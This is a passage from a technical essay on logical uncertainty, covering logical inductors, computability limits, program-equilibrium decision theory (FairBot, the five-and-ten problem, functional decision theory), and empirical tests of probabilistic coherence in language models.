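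The criterion does not guarantee that the prices of a single equivalent pair will agree on a given day. Suppose "Chip's code is 107" costs 90 cents today and "Chip's code is the 28th prime" costs 30 cents. A trader can gain 60 cents by buying the second and selling the first, but the criterion rules out only unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, however absurdly. The two prices must eventually converge, since otherwise a trader could repeat the trade day after day, but we cannot tell from the criterion when they will.

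This is also how logical induction avoids Elga and Rayo's chain argument. On any particular day, a logical inductor may assign a higher probability to "It is sunny and windy" than to "It is sunny", so no chain of obvious steps forces its probability for a remote theorem up to that of the axioms. But the man in their example is irrational because of what he thinks now, and a guarantee that such mistakes will become rare and small doesn't imply that a reasoner is competent today.

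Sentences that use different names for the same object behave differently. Suppose the language contains "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright", and the deductive process releases only logic and arithmetic. Then it never rules out worlds in which one sentence is true and the other false. A trader who buys one and sells the other always risks a loss, and nothing forces the prices together unless somebody adds "Hesperus is Phosphorus" to the list of theorems. So the arbitrage argument applies to Chip but not to Lois, as we should expect if Chip needs only to calculate and Lois needs information about the world.

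### What the theory leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To set one day's prices, it has to simulate a growing number of traders and search for prices that satisfy all of them at once. Guarding only against simpler traders, such as those that need at most n² steps, would make it faster, but the prices would not reflect patterns that only slower traders can find. The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor.

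The algorithm also cannot choose which statements to work on. It refines its prices without regard to which ones matter to anyone, so it would not prioritise the one logic problem that Watson needs answered before noon. The criterion concerns only prices, though other researchers have since designed agents that use logical inductors to make decisions.

It is also hard to see why a particular price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their 2017 paper that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent", and that there may be a more principled account of how individual inferences should change probabilities. If a price rises from 30 to 40 cents, it does so because the combined orders of many traders now balance at 40, which isn't a reason a mathematician could check. Skipper and Bjerring's model, by contrast, shows which rule of inference changed each credence, but its starting probabilities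 are arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open whether logical inductors make good use of old evidence, the problem that led Garber to logical uncertainty.

A stronger reason to take the criterion seriously is how much follows from it. "Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The algorithm is designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and the paper proves that ten others follow, including calibration and self-trust. One of the remaining five, which Gaifman suggested in 1964, is that a reasoner's confidence in a true generalisation about numbers should approach certainty as it checks more and more cases. No computable method can achieve this and also be coherent in the limit.

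### No program can compute the limit

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, June 2026) gives a more detailed account of what computable methods can't do. It starts from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough for science, which means including arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally to a computer.

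The framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982 gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function, so no program can compute one. If a formula could define it, "has probability 1" would define truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula does that.

Mercier and colleagues trace the trouble to Gaifman's condition, which sets the probability that some number has a property equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. The condition holds automatically if we consider only models whose objects are the ordinary whole numbers. They show that if a probability function satisfies the condition and gives probability 1 to everything Peano arithmetic proves, then it gives probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false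 one.

Suppose we drop the condition. We then require only that theorems of Peano arithmetic get probability 1, and that the probabilities of two sentences add up in the usual way if the theory proves that they aren't both true. Some functions that meet these requirements are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right value for each sentence. But none is computable. Nor can a program approach all the values steadily from below, or all of them steadily from above. The proof for the computable case runs as follows:

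1. Suppose that a program computes such a function. List all the sentences of arithmetic.
2. Go through the list, and at each point keep either the sentence or its negation, so that everything kept so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one of the two choices always works, and the program can find one by calculating the probabilities precisely enough.
3. The negation of a theorem has probability 0, so the program never keeps one. The result is a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and settles every sentence.
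4. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can produce such a theory.

A logical inductor is compatible with this result because its limit prices meet the requirements, but its prices on any given day need not. If the deductive process releases the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the limit prices are limit-computable, so a program can approach them, but it can't compute them.

The theorem also explains one of the things missing from logical induction, a general way to compute how long prices take to settle. Suppose a program could give, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of its limit. We could then compute the limit to any accuracy by running the logical inductor until that day and reading off the price. Since the theorem rules this out, no cleverer algorithm will come with such a program for every sentence. Useful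 programs of this kind could still exist for restricted families of sentences.

Gaifman's condition on generalisations fails in the same way. Peano arithmetic can prove every case of some true generalisations without proving the generalisations themselves. The limit price of such a generalisation is below $1, however many cases the deductive process confirms. By the result about Gaifman's condition, any other limit-computable assignment that gives every theorem probability 1 must also violate the condition somewhere.

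Mercier and colleagues think limit-computable probabilities are as useless to us as ones that arithmetic can't define, because at any finite stage we can't tell how close a guess is to the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they can usually say how fast the errors shrink. A defender of logical induction can reply that its best theorems concern the price of the nth sentence on day n, not the final price of each sentence. This is an advantage over a program that merely waits for proofs. But we can't tell from these theorems how large n has to be, so the objection still applies to anyone who wants to rely on a price today.

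Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for something less demanding, such as assigning probabilities over impossible worlds and requiring only that a person who has learned both A and that A implies B can conclude B. Garber imposed nearly the same condition in 1983, but it still allowed the scientist to choose probabilities on which Einstein's discovery would have counted against his theory.

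## What goes wrong when an agent does not recognise its own decision under another description?

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6,288 and 1,048. Anyone who sees one display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) apply this example to choices. If a program makes a choice, a copy of it can make the same choice elsewhere, and a person who studies the program can predict that choice. "What I will do", "what the copy will print" and "what she predicted" may therefore describe the same mathematical fact, the output of a certain function. An agent can miss this, just as Chip can miss that 107 is the 28th prime.

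Such cases matter in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised artificial agents, because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He may not know which game it is, but he can work out everything that follows from the rules of any game he considers, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Because she is smaller than that world, she can't work out everything that follows from what she knows about it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. She needs something like credences in unproved mathematical statements, including statements about what she will do.

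*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which perfect reasoning leads to a contradiction, so we may not be able to describe Emmy as a perfect reasoner first and add her limits later. One option pays 50 cents for certain. The other pays $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the 50 cents, and otherwise pays nothing. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will do. If the program will take the 50 cents, the other option is worth $1 and is better. If the program will take the other option, that option is worth nothing and the 50 cents is better. No deterministic agent can therefore know what its program will do and also choose the better option. Unlike Chip, this agent could not get out of its difficulty with more time.

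### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

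In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 points each. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it and leave that player with at most 1 point.

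But if somebody adds a comment to one copy, or translates it from Python into C++, both programs defect, because CliqueBot recognises its own decision only when the other program's text matches its own exactly. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider giving it a list of other acceptable texts, but then the programmer has to recognise them all in advance. CliqueBot could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both programs try this, neither ever finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, mentions a repair in which each program occasionally acts without running the other, so the chain of simulations ends.

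### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. When two FairBots meet, it looks as if each must wait for the other.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that whenever Peano arithmetic proves the conditional "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. For most sentences S, nobody can prove the conditional without already having a proof of S. FairBots are different because they act on what they prove. For two FairBots written in different ways, let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

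1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

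The argument doesn't depend on comparing the two programs' texts. Each FairBot needs to establish only what the other will do, not that they are the same program. FairBots therefore cooperate across programming languages, and even across different proof systems if the systems have enough in common.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues improve on it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 points.

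The outcome depends heavily on which statement a program tries to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots that search long enough defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof that two FairBots cooperate gives an equally long proof that two CupodBots defect. When a FairBot meets a CupodBot with the same search limit, swapping the actions turns each program into the other, so they must do opposite things. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

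### When the search has a limit

Because no computer can search through infinitely many proofs, Critch considers a FairBot that looks only at proofs shorter than k characters. If k is too small for any useful proof, two such programs both defect. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two programs cooperate once k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists to predict the result, and every one got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. Most expected each search to run until it hit the limit. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the cooperation result in the proof assistant Lean.

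When the length of proofs is limited, failing to find a proof is no longer good evidence that there isn't one. Duclaux and colleagues point out that "no proof of S has fewer than k characters" doesn't imply that S is false, and that proving there is no such short proof may itself take more than k characters. Yet FairBot defects after every failed search, whether the other program is hostile or is another FairBot that stopped searching a few characters too soon.

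Levine lists how large k has to be as an open problem, and giving a number would require repairing Critch's argument. Levine also suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence while it searches for a proof, and that logical induction could supply it.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 that the other program will cooperate. If this figure stays the same whatever the agent does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. If the other program will do whatever the agent does, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. To choose, the agent needs to know how likely the other program is to cooperate if the agent cooperates and how likely if the agent defects, but one of these conditionals is about something the agent won't do.

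### The five-and-ten problem

Conditionals of this kind cause trouble even when no other agent is involved. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, a program designed to get as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its premises include its own source code and the rule that it receives whichever bill it takes. It spends a limited time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. We would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

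Let P be the sentence "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the program finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's proof system can establish this by following steps 1 to 3.
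5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program therefore takes the $5.

Löb's theorem makes FairBots cooperate and makes this program take the worse bill because, in both cases, a program acts on a proof and its action makes the proved sentence true. The program that takes the worse bill hasn't made a logical error, since P is true, but P doesn't show what it would get by taking the $10.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that this program is slightly rigged, since it looks only for reasons to take the $5. A fairer program would look for any proof about what both options pay and take the better option according to the first one it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But we can replace the payment rule with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse. The sensible proof then gets longer while the misleading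 one hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first and lose $5 merely because the same rule is written in another way.

### Why credence in false mathematics is not enough

If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, its credences can't tell it what would happen if it did. The usual formula for conditional credence gives 0/0 here. An obvious remedy is to let the agent be a little unsure what its own program will do. Suppose that before choosing it has credence 0.99 that it will take the $5. These are two ways to fill in the rest:

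| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, gets $5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Takes $10, gets $10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Takes $10, gets $0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected payoff if it takes $10 | $10 | $0 |

The first agent takes the $10 and finds that it mispredicted its own choice. The second takes the $5, as it expected, and sees no sign of a mistake. The second agent's program determines that it takes the $5, so the world to which it gives probability 0.01 is impossible. A theory that permits impossible worlds without constraining them further allows both columns.

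We could require every world to respect the rule that the agent gets the bill it takes. That would handle this example, but we would still need a general way to decide which truths to keep. For example, we would need to decide whether, in a world where the agent's program gives a different output, a copy of the program does too.

An agent also can't evaluate an option by asking what taking it would be evidence for. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a bad option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays damaged its circuits. If it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to have somebody reset it. That inference may be correct, but it is a terrible reason not to take the best option. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that rejecting logical omniscience doesn't remove the problem. A logically omniscient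 agent must know its own choice in advance, but a limited agent may also work it out.

### Choosing with a logical inductor

An agent can still go wrong if it takes its conditionals from a logical inductor's prices rather than from arbitrary credences, even though no efficient trader can exploit those prices. Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that an agent may take the $5 for ever if it uses today's prices to calculate its expected payoff given each option and takes the option with the higher figure. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The bet is called off if the agent takes the $5. As long as the bet keeps the apparent value of the $10 low, the agent takes the $5, the trader gets its stake back, and it can make the same bet the next day. Other traders can't profit by correcting the price, because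 their bets are called off too.

One remedy is to make the agent take an option whenever it becomes too sure that it won't. The trader then loses money on those days, and the agent learns that the $10 is worth $10. But some options are too dangerous to try. An action may also have different effects when it is rare and unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled tendency to steal, but a single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. An agent that learned only from its random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable.

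*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the separate objection that the theory of logical inductors gives no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do. This is a particular drawback in games, where players want to know whether their opponents can predict them.

### Choosing for everything that computes the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question about the copy with functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would have the best results, imagining that output wherever something computes the function. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory,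 which compares what each act would cause, she should defect because her act has no effect on her twin. Under functional decision theory, she should imagine her twin's choice changing with hers, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

The theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. If two calculators both happen to be pink, imagining one of them green gives us no reason to imagine the other green. Critch makes a related point about FairBots. No program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, so when two FairBots cooperate, neither could have gained a point by printing "defect", even if they run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment.

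To apply the theory, an agent has to suppose that a function has an output it mathematically can't have. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false.

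Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians explore such suppositions by deriving consequences, and that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If it is false that the function outputs "defect", supposing that it does implies both that the twin defects and that she cooperates. The comparison with mathematicians also fails once the agent has worked out its own output, because it must then suppose something it knows to be false. Schwarz adds that the agent's credences under the supposition would violate the laws of probability, because the agent would presumably remain certain of axioms that rule the supposition out. A theory of limited reasoners can allow this, but it must still specify which consequences the agent should draw and which it should ignore.

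Schwarz also rejects some of the recommendations of functional decision theory. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once. Under this theory, you should not pay, because blackmailers seldom approach people who won't pay. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how well its followers do overall. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

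Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what an agent should do once it recognises its decision under another description, the agent must first recognise where else its function occurs. They deliberately leave open how it does this. Comparing program texts is too strict, as CliqueBot shows, and no program can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output.

### Learning from what options pay

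Oesterheld and colleagues avoid conditionals about untaken options altogether. Their theory concerns an agent that faces a decision every day. It chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives the reward. The theory assigns no value to the options it passed up. A hypothesis is an efficient procedure that recommends an option each day and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

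- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" is correct in every test, so the agent can never accumulate evidence against it. From some day on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least $10. Since it can't overestimate on average, it must take the $10 on nearly all days. It can't keep dismissing the $10 because of a bet that is always called off, since coverage requires the agent to actually test the hypothesis. In the problem about the sure 50 cents, a hypothesis that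 predicts $1 from the other option yields nothing whenever the agent tests it, and the agent learns to take the 50 cents.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions. Each day the program holds an auction in which hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to their wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

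This is a convincing solution to the five-and-ten problem, but the theory is less informative about games. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each more than 1 point on average. The theory is also limited to the current day's reward. The agent may also have to test a hypothesis that predicts a large reward from a disastrous option, which is acceptable only if the agent can survive the test.

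Demski defends the focus on long sequences by arguing that an agent that isn't logically omniscient may not have worked out which option is best. Even if it has all the relevant facts, it may not yet have learned how to respond to them. Demski concludes that we can't expect it to get any single decision right, on almost any definition of "right", and that a theory of rationality can assess only how the agent changes as it learns. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly deny that any theory could give the odds at which we should bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

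One objection is that we can recognise that a cat is pursuing a mouse, and doing it well, without knowing how cats evolved or learned to hunt. Cats also don't live long enough to converge on anything. Watson has only one chance to notice Moriarty's note before noon, and it would be odd if no theory could count ignoring it as a mistake. Demski's argument shows that we can't demand the best choice on every occasion, but it doesn't rule out a weaker demand, such as not overlooking something obvious.

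Learning from many decisions also requires the agent to recognise an option when it comes up again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a guarantee for a reliable option, but it holds only if an efficient program can pick that option out from each day's list. Suppose somebody hides the $5 and $10 bills behind two very large numbers each day, and always puts the $10 behind the one with an even number of prime factors. If no efficient program can tell which number that is, the agent can do no better than guess, and will average $7.50 however many days it has to learn.

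## Do language models treat two wordings of one proposition alike?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Researchers can check directly whether its answers depend on wording by asking it the same question in different words. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, how likely it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. The model answered 3 per cent. When they asked in a separate chat whether the death toll would reach four figures, it answered 10 per cent.

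Both questions are about the same event, so the answers should agree. But different answers don't necessarily mean that the model has two opinions about it, because each number also depends on how the researchers asked for it and read the reply.

### Reading a credence from a model

Researchers usually obtain a model's credence in one of two ways. They ask the model to state a probability, or they ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. These probabilities are available because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, the researcher ignores the other tokens and records a credence of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

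Reading probabilities from a model's first token can give very different results from asking the model to state them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026, with its reasoning mode switched off, on 160 items that each had exactly one of three labels. In most items, the model had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked the model whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 0.74 when read from the first token and 1.05 when the model stated them. On the first-token reading, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method rather than the model's judgement. The stated probabilities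 are also flawed, since 70 per cent of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

Chance can also produce a mismatch. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give the example of a model that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, both for a claim and for its negation. Its average answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, but the sum for a single pair is off by 0.3 on average. Imel and Qi add that the laws of probability alone don't require answers from separate conversations to agree, because each conversation gives the model a different context.

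Even a real mismatch wouldn't show that a model's stated probabilities misrepresent its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which compares the probabilities models state with the decisions they make, points out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

### Understanding as the absence of arbitrage

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) proposes that part of understanding something is giving answers that agree when one proposition is worded in two ways. It starts from the view that the meaning of an expression lies in the inferences it permits, and it treats a model's credences as prices. Roughly, a model understands a vocabulary if nobody can make a sure profit by trading on the logical relations between claims that use it.

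The law of one price requires a claim to get the same credence however we ask about it, whether in Russian or English, as a yes-or-no or a true-or-false question, or in one paraphrase or another. Other constraints come from logic. A world gives every claim the value 1 (true) or 0 (false), following some chosen rules of inference. Credences are coherent if they are a weighted average of worlds. A claim and its paraphrase are either both true or both false, so the worlds are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent credences are the pairs (p, p).

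Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its paraphrase.

1. A trader sells the model one share in the claim for 70 cents and buys one share in the paraphrase for 50 cents. That leaves 20 cents.
2. If the claim is true, the trader owes $1 on the first share and collects $1 on the second. If it is false, both shares are worth nothing.
3. So the trader keeps 20 cents either way.

To make profits comparable, Dragonevskiy limits a trader to buying and selling one share in total. With half a share of each, the sure profit is 10 cents. The credences are also 0.10 away from being coherent, since each has to move by that much to reach the nearest coherent pair, (0.6, 0.6). Earlier work had established that the two measures always agree.

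Traders are also limited in which claims they may combine. Those in class T₂ may combine a claim with its negation or with another wording of it. T₃ adds combinations of three claims, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". In general, a trader in Tₖ may use at most k claims, linked by a rule with at most k premises. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader in Tₖ can be sure of a profit above ε. The model in the example reaches degree (2, 0.10) for that pair but not (2, 0.05).

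The limit exists because a program can quickly check coherence at any fixed level, but nobody knows an efficient way to check a large set of claims all at once. Dragonevskiy takes the idea of bounded traders partly from logical induction, though here a single sure profit counts against a model, while a logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited profits. The limits also restrict prices in longer arguments. If each step uses one extra premise costing at least 99 cents, and the model's prices break each rule by at most 1 cent, then a conclusion ten steps from a certainty must cost at least 80 cents.

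Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can violate the law of one price even when the usual training succeeds perfectly. Suppose half of the training texts come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. A perfect predictor of these texts gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in an informal one. If these probabilities are used as prices, a trader can buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6. More text of the same kind doesn't close the gap, because the predictions are already perfect.

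One could object that the predictor is behaving rationally, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that when a user asks a question, the user chooses the style, and it carries no evidence about the answer. This reply is fair for paraphrases that are neutral. But someone must decide before the test which wordings are equivalent, so we can't use the definition to determine whether two sentences express one proposition.

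"Understanding" also seems too strong a word for what the definition measures. T₂ traders could not profit from a model that gave 0.5 to every claim, or from a consistent believer in a flat Earth. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

### Testing the definition on small models

Dragonevskiy measured four small models and had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for all of them. It was. A later analysis of the same data, however, found larger profits between a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format:

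| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit between the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 |

Because the language and the type of answer changed together, the figures don't show which of them mattered.

The profits also varied by subject. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 0.000 on claims about capital cities but 0.428 on claims about which mountain is higher. Dragonevskiy says that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". Yet the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.000 on both. A further check showed that both models were close to certain about almost everything, so some of their apparent coherence was overconfidence.

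Several faults in the tests looked like faults in the models. In one run, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an answer was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. A third format, with numbered choices, gave answers that barely correlated with those from the other two. Comparing prices between formats exposed these faults, but a trader can profit from them as easily as from a model's inconsistency.

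Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts while penalising it for whatever profit the best T₂ trader could make. The median profit from claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs lost accuracy as they became coherent. The model failed either by giving every claim a probability of 0.5 or by giving confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

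Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities prevented this in most of ten further runs. The mean profit between formats was 0.041, against 0.116 for models trained on the facts alone, and accuracy on new facts was about the same (85 and 83 per cent). Without the trader, the accuracy penalty left the profit at 0.137, so the improvement came from the trader. The method also roughly halved the profit for another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 0.125 to 0.061. It was less stable for Qwen2.5-7B, where one run in four fell to 51 per cent accuracy, although other settings seemed to avoid the problem.

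Phi-3.5-mini also stayed nearly coherent when Dragonevskiy negated claims with a phrase absent from training. The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the trader, so the model's coherence was not limited to the wording it had trained on. However, the test sentences came from the same families of templates as the training sentences, and nobody has yet tried the method on ordinary text.

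### Negations and entailed questions

An earlier study, Freedman and Toni's *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025), tested more demanding claims on models that are now old. It collected 517 claims of uncertain truth, for example that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and paired each with its negation, a more specific claim and a more general one. The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but those from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were off by more than 0.10 in 59 of 100 cases. Those from Llama 3 8B, also from 2024, were off by that much in 94 per cent of cases.

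GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability in only 66 per cent of cases, and the more general claim a higher one in 74 per cent. These figures probably understate how well it did, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. They argue that the two claims in a pair never have exactly the same probability, but a model that answers in round numbers may give both 70 per cent without making any real mistake.

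Later models have done better on negation. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 almost perfectly followed the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. In September 2026 they tested Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, and its totals differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. They also compared two wordings of the same alternative, "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z". The probabilities of the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average for Jev and by 0.106 for Qwen3.8-27B with the first-token method.

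Li and colleagues compare these results with support theory, an account of how people judge descriptions of events. As the theory predicts for people, Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than 1 (1.14 on average), while Qwen3.8-27B's added up to only 0.71. The theory also predicts that replacing "not X" with "Y or Z" should raise the probability, but both models gave "Y or Z" the lower probability.

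In October 2026, Imel and Qi compared the effect of rewording a claim with that of replacing it by its opposite. They tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, on 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. The mismatch between opposites was two to ten times larger than the change that a paraphrase produced. In a separate simulation, the probabilities that Qwen3-4B gave to a claim and to its opposite added up to 1.18 on average instead of 1, as though it favoured whichever claim it was given.

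Averaging the probability a model gives a claim with 1 minus the probability it gives the opposite claim forces the two answers to agree. Imel and Qi found that this reduced the average error over the two wordings. But after the models had seen one another's answers over several rounds, averaging beat the better of the two original wordings for only one model in three.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested much stronger models as forecasters, and in September 2026 they reported results for fifteen, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of a share's returns and gave probabilities for 14 related events on the next day, with a separate conversation for each event. In one especially bad case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to one range of returns and 0.3833 to the next, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the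 two ranges together.

The sure profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, as Daniel Paleka and colleagues found in 2025 for other forecasting questions. But the fifteen models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy.

In further tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave less coherent answers when the request mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70 per cent. Some irrelevant remarks raised the profit about tenfold. Little of the incoherence was due to chance, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The profit almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one message.

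Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with 30 sets of questions about world events. Across separate chats, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every pairing of model and rule. Within one chat, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set for the 2026 model Gemma 4 31B. The researchers suggest that the models can apply the rules but do not keep a common representation from one chat to the next.

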